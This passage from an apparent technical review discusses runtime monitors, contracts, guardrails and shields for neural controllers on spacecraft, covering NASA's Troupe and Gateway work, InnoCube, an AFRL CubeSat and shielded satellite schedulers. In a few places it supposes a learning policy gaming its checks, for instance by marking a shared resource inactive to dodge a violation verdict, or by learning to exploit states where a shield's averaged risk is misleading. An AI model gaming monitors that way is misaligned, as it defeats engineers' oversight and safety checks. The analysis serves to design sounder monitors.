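Also in March 2026, NASA paused Gateway indefinitely to focus on a base on the Moon's surface, according to The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Hallam (2026), in *NASA plans moon base instead of orbital lunar station*, calls the decision a cancellation and puts the cost of the base at about $20 billion. NASA has since continued with the base, and Dinner (2026), in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*, gives 2032 as the target date.

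Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) describes three demonstration missions on the lunar surface that reuse technology from Gateway's habitation module and whose aims include autonomy. It is unclear whether they will use any part of VSM. Gateway never launched, so all the evidence about VSM's contracts comes from development and simulation.

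### Troupe, from a hazard to a monitor

Troupe, a project at NASA's Ames Research Center, is developing a group of rovers that map their surroundings together. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues trace one of the project's safety problems from an assurance case to a running monitor. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its mission. One hazard in Troupe's assurance case is that a rover might misjudge its position and hit an obstacle.

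The rover's software uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from noisy sensor readings. Very large errors in the readings can make the filter's estimates inaccurate, so the team added checks to catch these errors before they reach the filter. The team initially estimated that the checks would catch 99% of them.

Engineers then write requirements for the checks in FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), a NASA program that accepts a restricted form of English. One of Troupe's requirements concerns the quality score that comes with each position:

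whenever pos_qf_critical LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy pos_qf_low

LOCIO is the application that works out the rover's position. The sentence requires the position quality to improve to "low" within a second whenever it is critical. FRET divides each requirement into six fields: the scope (when it applies, here the whole run), the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. It then translates the sentence into temporal logic. Engineers can change the signals in a built-in simulator and see when the requirement fails. For example, if the quality jumped straight from critical to good, the requirement would fail unless the code that computes pos_qf_low also sets it to true when the quality is good.

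The rovers run on NASA's core Flight System (cFS), in which separate applications exchange messages over a shared software bus. Sljivo and colleagues connected monitors from two tools, Copilot and R2U2, to the bus. Copilot turns a specification into C code that runs in predictable time and fixed memory, and a companion tool proves that the code matches the specification. Ogma, another NASA tool, wraps the code in a complete cFS application that subscribes to the messages it needs and publishes the results. R2U2 runs once a second in its own application.

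In *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, Goodloe, Scott and Perez compare running a monitor as a separate application with building checks into the components. A separate application treats the other components as black boxes and sees only the messages they publish, while a built-in check can also inspect a component's internal state. They also admit that in Copilot's early years they never argued to flight-safety officials that their monitors reduced the hazards found in a hazard analysis. Troupe's method starts from such a hazard, so each monitor's purpose is clear.

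In the experiment, one rover stood on a table for a minute. The team then moved it around on the table, took it off and put it back, and later carried it away quickly. The violations that Copilot counted coincided with implausible position and speed estimates. R2U2 detected failures of the quality requirement only during start-up. After that, the quality never became critical, so the requirement held without being tested.

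The experiment shows that the chain from hazard to live display in the control room works. It provides little evidence about monitoring decisions made by software, because people were moving the rover. A count of detected errors cannot confirm the 99% estimate, because it leaves out the errors the monitor missed. To check the estimate, the team would need an independent record of the rover's actual position.

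### Named tasks and visible behaviour

A monitor can check a decision only if the decision appears in the trace. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, sort the properties that a monitor might check on an autonomous aircraft into five levels, from a single part to the rules for the whole operation. They treat neural networks as black boxes. Their levels describe how abstract a property is, not what information it requires, but their examples also differ in that respect:

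| Level | Observable from outside | Requires a component's own labels or a model |
|---|---|---|
| Item (one part) | The lidar produces a value every second | |
| System (related parts) | Acceleration readings match the change in velocity | The software tracks a landing site for three seconds before classifying it as usable |
| Aircraft (several systems) | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within a second | The software classifies an intruding aircraft as a threat once it comes too close |
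| Mission | The aircraft reaches A, then B, then G | There is always another route to a landing site within 200 metres |
| Operation | The aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds of an emergency helicopter entering the airspace | The battery still allows at least two emergency options |

More abstract properties are not always harder to monitor. An outside observer with a position sensor can check the order in which the aircraft reaches its waypoints. But to check that "there is always another route", which the aircraft may never take, a monitor needs either the planner's list of routes or its own model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The properties about landing sites and intruders only require the perception software to publish its labels.

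VSM and Troupe publish much of this information. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* describes a VSM prototype with a separate planner, execution system and fault manager, so engineers can write rules about what passes between them. VSM's timelines consist of named tasks from a database that also holds their constraints. This must be largely why the team found it straightforward to generate contracts automatically. In Troupe, the decision-making application's states have names and definitions, so R2U2 can check whether the application moves between them correctly.

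Even the more complicated behaviour in VSM has named parts. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the planner builds a response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth from simpler behaviours. The schedule limited changes to the flight software, so the team chose this method, which let engineers change what the station would do by changing data and still see which behaviours the new response contained.

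A neural policy usually has no such named parts, because nobody assigned its internal activations meanings such as "recovering from a power fault". A designer could train the network to output a mode name with each command, and a monitor could then check rules about those names. But a correct sequence of names would not show that the network's commands were based on the modes it named.

### A neural policy in the planner's place

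If NASA replaced VSM's planner with a neural policy that received the same telemetry and issued the same commands, many of the contracts would still work, as would most of CySat-I's hardware rules. R2U2 could check that telemetry is recent and within range, that no two tasks use a shared resource at once, and that the equipment carries out commands. For example, Sljivo and colleagues suggest a rule for Troupe that a rover must start moving soon after a command to drive forward. If it does not, the motor current helps distinguish a failed motor from wheels spinning in dust.

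Clauses about the plan would be more vulnerable because they depend on what the policy outputs. R2U2 can still check a full timeline against the task constraints, but if the policy outputs only the next command, a clause such as "every plan includes a way to abort the docking" no longer refers to anything. An engineer could replace it with "an abort command stops the docking within ten seconds", which is observable. But the new clause tests the abort only when someone uses it, whereas the monitor could use the original to reject a bad plan beforehand.

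The assumptions would also capture less of what the policy depends on. For a conventional planner, engineers can usually list the data it uses and the range in which each calculation is valid. A network may depend on patterns in its training data that nobody has identified, such as two temperatures always rising together. Every reading could be within range while the combination was unlike anything in training. If the policy then chose badly, the contract would correctly return "false", but engineers could not tell from that verdict that unfamiliar input was the cause. Adding "the input resembles the training data" to the assumptions would require a statistical test, which would have its own error rates.

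Some of the prototype's reactions would also fail for a neural network. A second try makes sense for a component that can search for another plan, but a network that always gives the same output for the same input would repeat its mistake. A network also has no reduced procedure to fall back on when an assumption fails, unless engineers build one separately.

Engineers would have to repeat the timeline simulations before each upload of new weights, and could not do so for a policy that learns during the mission. In both cases, they could no longer compare versions task by task, because a small change in the weights can affect any decision.

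The contracts may need to change as well. A new component can safely replace an old one if it works under the same or weaker assumptions and provides the same or stronger guarantees. An updated policy might violate this condition unnoticed, for instance by relying on a sensor that the old version ignored. *Swarm Mentality* (Kempa, Cramer and Frank, 2022) recommends deriving monitors for groups of spacecraft from the project's written requirements, but warns that hidden assumptions can enter if engineers do not track changes to those requirements closely. Tracking is harder with a learning policy, because its assumptions can change while the written requirements stay the same.

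Learning creates a further problem if the policy can influence the assumption. If training penalises every "false" verdict on the shared-resource contract, the policy could learn to share the resource properly or to mark it as inactive while two tasks are still using it. In the second case, R2U2 would report "inactive" and there would be no penalty. To prevent this, engineers would have to take the resource's status from a signal that the policy can't set, or add a rule that no task may use an inactive resource.

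## Two neural networks that steered satellites in orbit

Neural policies have steered satellites, but in much narrower jobs than planning for a space station. In October 2025, a network from the University of Würzburg turned a small satellite to a requested attitude (the direction it faces). In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that another network had kept a CubeSat's sensor near a target direction and away from the Sun. Both satellites carried software that checked the network, but only some of that software would still work unchanged after new weights were uploaded.

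### Wheel commands on InnoCube

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin. It has been in orbit since January 2025 and uses three reaction wheels to turn. When a motor spins a wheel faster in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments of up to fifteen minutes in which a neural network took over from the satellite's ordinary attitude controller.

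Once a second, the network received 39 numbers. Most of them described how far the satellite was from the requested attitude, how fast it was rotating, how fast the wheels were spinning, and the local magnetic field, at the current moment and the one before it. The inputs also included the network's last commands. The network returned a torque command for each of the three wheels. It had three hidden layers of 64 units, took up about 105 kB, and needed 38 milliseconds per decision on a 40 MHz microcontroller.

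The network learned entirely in simulation. The reward was high when the satellite came within about 1 degree of the requested attitude, moderate when it moved closer, and negative when it moved away. To keep the network from relying on one exact model of the satellite, the simulator varied the moments of inertia (resistance to turning) by up to 15% and added sensor noise based on vacuum-chamber tests.

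The first test took place on 30 October 2025, as InnoCube passed over a ground station. The satellite started about 149 degrees away from the requested attitude. It came within 1 degree on all three axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) calls the test a world first and quotes a team member on a new class of "intelligent, adaptive and self-learning" control systems. However, the network did not learn in orbit, as its weights stayed fixed during each experiment.

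Djebko and colleagues did change the network's weights between experiments. They had first trained it without any limit on how fast the satellite could rotate. After the upload, the operators set a limit of 20 degrees per second on each axis, which the network might have exceeded on a large turn. The team therefore trained it further on the ground, with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, and flew the new version in December.

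In one December test, the new version made seven turns in a row and came within 1 degree of the target on every axis each time. InnoCube's ordinary controller did so in three of seven turns, but its designers had tuned it for tasks that needed an accuracy no better than 17 degrees. The network also completed all six turns in a test with more varied starting attitudes. The turns took longer than in simulation, with those of 120 degrees taking 44 to 96 seconds instead of 36 to 38. The wheels sometimes failed to respond near zero speed, and they could take up to 20 seconds to react after being switched on. The simulator had modelled neither fault, so the network handled conditions that were absent from its training.

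These errors are relative to the satellite's estimate of its attitude, which came only from adding up gyroscope readings. The training simulator assumed a typical constant gyroscope error of about 0.1 degrees per second on the satellite's long axis. An uncorrected error of that size would turn the real satellite 6 degrees away from the estimate in a minute, and the telemetry would still show good pointing. The team intended to test only whether the network could follow the estimate, and the results show that it could.

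### The Safety Cage

InnoCube's Safety Cage consisted of limits that operators could adjust by radio and a module that enforced them independently of the controller. The attitude software reduced excessive torque and wheel-speed commands to fixed maximums. The module compared telemetry with its limits, including the limit of 20 degrees per second. If a reading exceeded a limit, the software would switch off the active controller and send no more commands to the wheels until an operator reset the system.

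A satellite can gain only as much spin from a wheel as the wheel's change of speed provides, so the wheel-speed limit bounds the satellite's rotation whatever the network commands. With the inertias that Djebko and colleagues give, a wheel that goes from rest to its December maximum would set a motionless InnoCube turning at about 12 degrees per second around either of its short axes, and at about 24 around its long axis, where it is easiest to turn. The long-axis bound is too high to guarantee that the rotation stays within 20 degrees per second, so the module still has to check the rotation itself.

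That check detects a violation only after it has happened, and switching off the controller does not slow the satellite's rotation. The fallback is acceptable because InnoCube can tumble safely. Solar panels on each of its long sides produce enough power however it tumbles. A satellite with panels on only one side would need a fallback that actively turned it towards the Sun.

No reading ever triggered the Safety Cage in orbit, so the flights provide no evidence about how well the shutdown works. Its rules were plain limits, not temporal-logic formulas, though an engineer could easily write them as such. If r stands for "the rotation is at most 20 degrees per second on every axis" and e for "an experiment is running", the rotation limit is G r. The fifteen-minute limit on experiments, at one reading per second, is

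G (e → F[0,900] ¬e)

### Attitude waypoints on AFRL's CubeSat

AFRL (2026) announced its flight on 28 July 2026. According to the announcement, operators uploaded the network to a CubeSat already in orbit, where it controlled the satellite's orientation "within a single orbit and without human intervention". *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical account.

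Unlike Würzburg's network, this one chose attitude waypoints, and the satellite's conventional control system calculated how to turn to each one. The target was a direction defined relative to the satellite's orbit. In a frame that travels round the Earth with the satellite, the Sun moves across the sky, so it can drift towards the target. The network had to balance keeping the sensor within 30 degrees of the target with keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

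Before the flight, the team ran increasingly realistic tests. It started with thousands of simulations using textbook physics, including searches for conditions that would make the controller fail, and then used a more detailed model of the satellite. In ten further tests, the network ran on the flight processor while an ordinary computer simulated the satellite's response to each waypoint. Another eight tests added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. In the tests on the flight processor, the team found that the network was sending waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that the waypoint calculation contained an error. The team corrected both problems on the ground.

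In orbit, the satellite followed the target until the Sun approached and then turned aside. It stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun, but from about 1,250 seconds it was more than 30 degrees from the target. Hobbs and colleagues compared the flight with all three kinds of ground test and found that the attitudes mostly agreed to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns. Because they made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, it is good evidence that the simulators reproduce the satellite's motion but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted this flight.

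### The Sun rule as a formula

Two propositions are enough to express the requirements:

- s: "the sensor points at least 45 degrees away from the Sun"
- m: "the sensor points within 30 degrees of the target"

The Sun rule is G s. For one 90-minute orbit with a reading every second, the bounded version in MLTL is

G[0,5400] s

As with most of the rules on CySat-I, nearly all of this rule's content is in its proposition, s. A verdict of "false" would mean the Sun is already inside the forbidden zone, so an engineer who wants advance warning has to add a margin to s, for example by using 50 degrees instead of 45.

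G m was false from about 1,250 seconds. This was not necessarily the network's fault, because the two requirements can conflict. The sensor can be at most 30 degrees from the target, so if the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target, no attitude is also 45 degrees from the Sun. R2U2's contract operator could separate the two cases. If c stands for "the Sun is at least 15 degrees from the target", the contract is

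c => m

The verdict is "inactive" when the requirements conflict and "false" when the satellite could have met both but did not. In practice, c would need a wider margin because the satellite takes time to turn back after the Sun has passed.

According to the published accounts, AFRL did not fly a temporal-logic monitor of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues describe guardrails that check states and commands against limits, but mention no temporal formulas. A guardrail can be built on temporal logic, as in the shield for a learned satellite scheduler, but neither account of this flight mentions such a guardrail.

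### Guardrails in shadow mode

The CubeSat carried two kinds of safety system. Its guardrails read the satellite's state and the network's output, while a watchdog called BetterNet read the network's internal activations to predict how well the network would perform. BetterNet is unrelated to the watchdog task that restarted CySat-I when its battery was low. According to AFRL, both systems ran in "shadow mode", showing how they would have responded without changing what the satellite did.

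Guardrails differ in how they detect a problem and in how they respond to it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two options for each:

| Type | What it does | Example with the Sun rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit detection | Compares the present state with a mathematical limit | Is the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun? |
| Predictive ("implicit") detection | Projects the motion forward and checks the result | Will the sensor still be 45 degrees away in a minute? |
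| Switching | Hands control to another controller | Turn the solar panels to the Sun and contact the ground |
| Filtering | Changes the network's command as little as possible | Turn towards the target, but more slowly |

The backup controller may only prevent the immediate danger, or it may be a simpler program that can finish the mission. In either case, the switch must happen while the backup can still keep the satellite safe. The proofs behind Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex address this requirement.

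A filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. Among the commands that satisfy every constraint, it looks for the one closest to the network's. A control barrier function supplies the constraints. Let h be the margin, here the angle between the sensor and the Sun minus 45 degrees. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. If α is 0.1 per second, the sensor may approach the limit at 1 degree per second when the margin is 10 degrees, but only at 0.1 degrees per second when the margin is 1 degree. A margin that starts out positive can therefore shrink towards zero but never reach it. This holds for any sequence of commands from any network, provided that the model of the satellite is accurate and the satellite can always turn as the filter requires.

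A filter like this needs access to low-level commands such as torques. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a guardrail with access only to waypoints has to switch controllers or use a "command governor", which adjusts the target given to a controller instead of the controller's output. Such guardrails tend to intervene more often than necessary, and they can't directly enforce limits on torque or speed. AFRL's network produced waypoints, so its guardrails probably had the same restriction, although neither account states which type flew.

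On the ground, AFRL has tested guardrails that do intervene. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that most of those designed for a spacecraft-inspection task ran in well under 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for space. Another guardrail kept a sensor out of a cone-shaped forbidden zone on a rotating test platform at Georgia Tech.

Because the guardrails ran in shadow mode, the flight could not test whether their interventions would have kept the sensor away from the Sun. If a guardrail would have replaced a waypoint at 1,000 seconds, for example, the satellite followed the network's waypoint anyway, so every later reading comes from a flight that the guardrail would have changed. The record can still show when the guardrail would first have intervened and whether that was a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues insist that ground tests of the network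 must be "closed-loop", so that each decision affects the next reading, but the guardrails did not get a test of this kind in orbit.

The guardrail results are still unpublished. Hobbs and colleagues judged a full analysis too long for their paper and left it for later work. They cite a conference paper on stress-testing neural controllers with guardrails, but they cite it for the simulation searches for failures before the flight. The Aerospace Corporation's *AEROSPACE SESSIONS AT 2026 ASCEND* lists that paper for 20 May 2026.

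### BetterNet's warning

BetterNet is a statistical model that the team fitted on the ground. They simulated many flights with the network in control and recorded its inner-layer activations and whether the satellite met its pointing and Sun requirements. BetterNet used the activations to estimate the probability of success. It also calculated an outlier score, which is high when the activations are unlike those in the simulations and the estimate is therefore less reliable.

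On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement. A controller warned then would have had almost six minutes to respond. The outlier score stayed low, and a monitor for m would have given no warning.

The result is encouraging but concerns a single event. Hobbs and colleagues do not give an alarm threshold for BetterNet, and one flight is not enough to estimate how often it would raise false alarms. Because the outlier score was low, the flight also did not test whether BetterNet can detect unfamiliar situations.

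A short calculation might have given the same warning of the conflict without any data from inside the network, because the satellite's orbit and the Sun's position are predictable. The frame that travels with the satellite turns once per orbit, so the Sun can move across it by up to 4 degrees a minute, or about 23 degrees in 350 seconds. BetterNet would be more useful for failures that engineers cannot calculate in advance, but this flight did not include one.

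### What new weights do to each system

If operators replace the network, the Sun rule keeps its meaning, because the angle between the sensor and the Sun does not depend on the network's weights. InnoCube's limit of 20 degrees per second does not depend on them either, and it stayed in force when the team replaced the network between October and December. A new network may approach a limit more often, so a guardrail may intervene more often and the mission may suffer, but nobody has to recalculate the limit.

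Predictive guardrails require more care when the network's weights change. A guardrail that predicts the motion with the network still in control must use the new weights, or it will predict the old network's behaviour. New weights do not affect the prediction if it assumes that a fixed backup controller takes over.

BetterNet has to be refitted after an update to the network, even if the network's behavior stays the same. If an update swaps two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, the network still produces the same waypoints for every input, and each guardrail based on those waypoints reaches the same result. But BetterNet now reads each unit's activation in the other's place, so its estimates may be wrong. An ordinary update also changes which situations the network handles well, so the old record of successes and failures no longer describes the network in use.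 The outlier score might rise after such a change, but this isn't guaranteed.

Earlier monitors of this type have the same dependence. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) defines a monitor in terms of one particular image classifier and its training set. The monitor stores which units were active for each correctly classified training image, and treats a new pattern as familiar if it is close to a stored one. *Into the Unknown* (2020) also adapts the monitor or retrains the network as new classes of image appear, but this requires labelled examples of those classes.

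For a satellite, the labels would record whether the network met its requirements. Training a model to predict failure requires examples of failure, which operators do not want to collect in orbit. They can generate these examples in a simulator, as AFRL's team did, if there is time before the satellite starts using the new weights.

### Three phases of learning

Hobbs and colleagues expect learning to move from the ground into space in at least three phases. At first, engineers train the network on the ground and the satellite only runs it, which leaves plenty of time for testing. Later, engineers continue training it on the ground with new flight data, and operators periodically upload new weights. Eventually, the satellite may train its network on board.

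AFRL's flight belongs to the first phase. The Würzburg team came closer to the second, since it flew two versions of its network on the same satellite. InnoCube's software can store several sets of weights and load any of them on command, so updating the network does not require changes to the Safety Cage. However, the team retrained the network in response to new safety limits and did not use flight data to improve it. The team also deliberately did not simulate the wheel faults it had observed, so that it could test how well the network would cope with them.

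Engineers could refit BetterNet before each upload in the second phase, but perhaps not in time in the third, when Hobbs and colleagues expect safety to "rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails". Relying on guardrails based on the satellite's state is reasonable. But a watchdog fitted to activations would be least reliable in this phase, unless it could be refitted on board as fast as the network learned. Hobbs and colleagues also say that verifying continuous learning in orbit is beyond the scope of their work and will need further techniques.

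Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, likewise treat continual updates to a policy's weights as a separate research direction. Some of the policies they review adapt during flight, at least in simulation, by keeping a memory of recent observations while their weights stay fixed. For policies whose weights change, they recommend checking that each update preserves the abilities engineers have already tested, and being able to restore the previous version.

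### How little has flown

Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft, from a search that ran to October 2026. They sorted each paper by its main form of testing:

| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical test platform on the ground | 4 |
| Closed-loop tests with spacecraft hardware | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
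| Simulation with random variations or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed simulation of the physics | 6 |
| Simple or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The three papers on orbital tests describe two flights. One paper covers InnoCube's flight, and the other two cover that of Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. An earlier European project on the satellite OPS-SAT does not count as a flight test, because its runs in orbit tested the surrounding software without the learned controller.

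Lu and colleagues do not include AFRL's flight, which brings the number to at least three. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reported another test in August, so the number may be higher.

Of these three flights, Astrobee's is the only one in which a safety response is known to have interrupted the learned controller. The system went into a safe recovery during the robot's first attempt to return to its dock. The second attempt succeeded, but an operator had to start it.

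## A shield for a learned satellite scheduler

The networks on InnoCube and AFRL's CubeSat decided how to point a satellite towards a target that people had chosen. A scheduler has a broader job, closer to that of Gateway's planner. It decides whether the satellite should take the next picture, recharge its battery or send data to the ground. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have trained neural networks to do this in simulation and put shields around them. Engineers compute a shield from a temporal-logic safety formula and a model of the plant. The shield either allows or replaces each action the network proposes.

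Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, go through the whole procedure for a simulated Earth-imaging satellite. Every three minutes, a small network picks one of four modes:

- charging, with the solar panels towards the Sun
- momentum dumping, which slows the reaction wheels (they gradually speed up as they counteract outside forces on the satellite)
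- imaging mode A
- imaging mode B

The task is to take at least five pictures, alternating between targets A and B. A picture counts only if the satellite is pointing within 0.008 radians (about half a degree) of the target and is almost still. The battery must never fall below 20%, and the wheels must never exceed 80% of their maximum speed. These goals conflict because the satellite can't take pictures while it is charging or dumping momentum.

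### From a formula to an automaton

Two propositions are enough to state the safety rule:

- b: "the battery charge is below 20%"
- w: "the wheel speed is above 80% of the maximum"

The rule is then G ¬(b or w). This is a safety formula, so a finite trace is enough to prove any violation. Reed and colleagues therefore negate it to get F (b or w) and convert that into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states in which each new reading determines the next state. This automaton needs only two states. It starts in "no violation so far", moves to "violated" the first time b or w holds, and stays there.

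Rules that involve memory need an automaton with more states. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has been in a wet area and must not enter its charging station until it has visited a drying area or three steps have passed. The automaton's states have to record how long ago the robot was wet. The rest of the construction is the same for both rules.

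Reed and colleagues also use automata to train the network. They translate the imaging task into an automaton and reward the network for each step towards the automaton's final state, so nobody has to design a reward by hand. They trained some networks on the task alone and others with the safety rule added to the automaton, so that a violation subtracted a point and ended the training run.

### A safety model with 100 states

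The automaton for the safety rule is only a monitor. To prevent violations, a shield must also estimate where each action will lead. Basilisk, the physics simulator that Reed and colleagues used, can calculate this for a fully specified satellite, but a full specification may include thousands of quantities. Their safety model keeps only the battery charge, the wheel speed and the satellite's rate of rotation. They divided the possible values of these three into 100 regions.

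They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of region and mode, four million in all. Each run started with the three quantities somewhere inside the region and other conditions, such as the satellite's orientation, set at random. They then counted how often the satellite ended up in each region. For example, if 300 of the 10,000 runs ended with the battery below 20%, that outcome has a probability of 0.03 in the model. The result is a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain but has a separate set of probabilities for each action.

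The last step combines the model with the automaton. Each state of the combined model consists of a region and an automaton state, so violating the rule means reaching one of a known set of states.

Earlier shields allowed an action only if no possible course of events could end in a violation. No action in this model met that standard, presumably because an unlucky series of outcomes can lead to a violation from any region. Reed and colleagues therefore accept a violation probability of up to 0.05.

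### Three shields

They computed three shields from the same model. The one-step shield allows an action if the probability of violating the rule at the next step is below 0.05. It ignores later steps, so it may allow an action that leaves the satellite with nothing safe to do.

The two-step shield rules out these dead ends. It starts with the set of states that violate the rule, then adds every state where all available actions have at least a 5% chance of landing in the set. It repeats this with the enlarged set until no more states qualify. The shield then allows an action if its chance of landing in the final set is below 5%.

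The Q-optimal shield accounts for how dangerous each dead end is. For every state, it uses the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. Reed and colleagues calculate these probabilities by dynamic programming, working backwards from the violations. The risk of an action is the average of these probabilities over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. The shield allows the action if this risk is below 0.05.

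Suppose the network proposes taking a picture when the battery is fairly low. In this invented example, taking the picture has a 1% chance of violating the rule immediately and a 30% chance of leading to a state where even the best action has a 10% chance of violating it. All other outcomes are harmless.

| Shield | Risk of taking the picture | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.01 | allow |
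| Two-step | 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 | replace |
| Q-optimal | 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.04 | allow |

If no action is below the limit, the one-step and two-step shields choose the action most likely to bring the satellite back to a safe state. The Q-optimal shield chooses the action with the lowest long-term risk. All the heavy calculation happens beforehand, so in flight the software only has to find the current region and look up the permitted actions.

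The limit of 0.05 applies to each decision, so none of the three shields guarantees that the risk for a whole mission stays below 5%. If each of the 90 decisions in a simulated mission carried a 5% risk, only about 1% of missions would finish without a violation (0.95^90 ≈ 0.01). The Q-optimal shield accounts for the whole future, but its risk figure assumes that the satellite follows the safest possible course after the present action. The network may instead propose another risky action three minutes later, which the shield will also allow if the new figure is below the limit.

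### A thousand simulated missions

Reed and colleagues tested each combination of network and shield on 1,000 simulated missions, with random orbits and targets. Each mission lasted three orbits. The ranges in this table cover the three shields, which gave similar results:

| Network trained on | Shield in use | Task completed | Safety rule violated | Actions replaced per successful mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
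| Task only | never | 92.7% | 55.3% | |
| Task and safety rule | never | 90.9% | 11.7% | |
| Task only | after training | 79–82% | 0.2–0.6% | 13–14 |
| Task and safety rule | after training | 85–86% | 0.4–0.9% | about 4 |
| Task only | during and after training | 62–65% | 0.5–1.0% | 41–44 |
| Task and safety rule | during and after training | 73–75% | 0.2–1.2% | 47–49 |

The shields reduced violations to about 1% or less in every case. They also prevented the complete loss of the satellite, which had ended 10.9% of unshielded missions for the network trained only on the task. However, the networks completed fewer tasks with shields. The drop was smallest for networks that had learned the safety rule without a shield, because the shield had little left to correct.

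Networks that trained with a shield did worst. The shield replaced over half of their actions, and in unsuccessful missions it replaced 60 to 67 of the 90 actions. This happened because training did not penalise replaced actions. If a network proposed taking a picture with a nearly empty battery, the shield would recharge the battery instead, so the network had no incentive to learn to recharge it itself. In August 2026, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub of the Colorado group published a remedy. *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking* reports that penalising each intervention during training led to higher rewards and fewer interventions in later tests.

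The violation rates were far lower than the guarantees require. Reed and colleagues expected the shields to differ more, given their different guarantees, and suspect that the safety model is too pessimistic. For example, the model records how fast the wheels are spinning but not in which direction, so it assigns the same probabilities to a manoeuvre that slows a wheel down as to one that speeds it up.

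### How a new policy can change the odds

These shields at first appear independent of the policy. The safety model assigns probabilities to actions regardless of which network proposes them, so operators could upload new weights and keep the same shield.

However, Reed and colleagues define each probability as an expected value under some distribution over the states in a region. Their random starting conditions determined that distribution, but in flight the policy influences which of those states the satellite visits.

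Suppose an action leads to a violation with probability 0.4 in one tenth of a region's states and is harmless in the rest. Its average probability of violation is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so it passes the limit of 0.05. If half of a new policy's visits to the region are in the dangerous tenth, the true probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, four times the limit. The shield still allows the action, because it still uses the region's stored probability of 0.04.

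This could easily happen on a satellite. Suppose the region is "charge between 20% and 30%" and the dangerous tenth is the last few minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. A policy that takes pictures at random times will reach low charge at random points in the orbit. One that has learned to take pictures throughout the sunlit part will tend to reach low charge just before dark. More simulations would not help, because they would still measure the wrong average. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error on a probability near 0.05 is already only about 0.002.

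Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold for the safety model, whose probabilities come from a simulator. In their tests, though, the shields worked about equally well for eight differently trained networks.

A longer study from the same university provides stronger evidence. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites* (2025), Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested the same types of shield on a more complicated satellite that could choose among 32 upcoming targets. They trained three policies on three-orbit missions and tested them on 90-orbit missions. The first policy trained under normal conditions. The second trained with an extra disturbance that sped up the wheels, which made it more cautious. The third trained with such generous battery and wheel limits that it never learned to recharge. A satellite counted as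 lost if its battery ran out or its wheels exceeded their maximum speed.

| Policy | Survived 90 orbits without a shield | Survived with a computed shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 49.8% | 99.8–100% | about 6% |
| Training with a disturbance | 76.7% | 100% | under 4% |
| Training without safety limits | 0% | 99.8–100% | 37–38% |

Without a shield, the policy that never learned to recharge lasted 2.4 orbits on average. The shields kept it running as reliably as the other policies, but intervened much more often. The intervention rate also depended strongly on the policy in an earlier study that Schaub co-authored. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) reports that a learned policy in that study never activated the satellite's safety system, whereas a rule-based policy activated it 6.85% of the time.

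Frequent intervention also affects when the satellite works. The policy without safety training recharged only when the shield forced it to, sometimes above a cluster of targets, so it collected less reward than the other policies when targets were dense.

These results suggest that the averages are good enough for a wide range of policies. But all the tests ran in simulators built on Basilisk, the same software that supplies the probabilities, and nobody trained a policy to find the regions where an average is misleading. A policy that keeps learning in orbit might find them without anyone intending it to. If a risky picture earns a reward and the shield allows it, training will make the policy more likely to take that picture. A penalty for interventions would not prevent this, because the shield does not intervene.

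Whitney and Melville put a learned policy on an orbiting CubeSat to choose between drifting, charging and momentum dumping, but they did not let it issue commands. They planned to let it recommend actions to human operators next, and to let it act alone only after that.

### Ranges instead of averages

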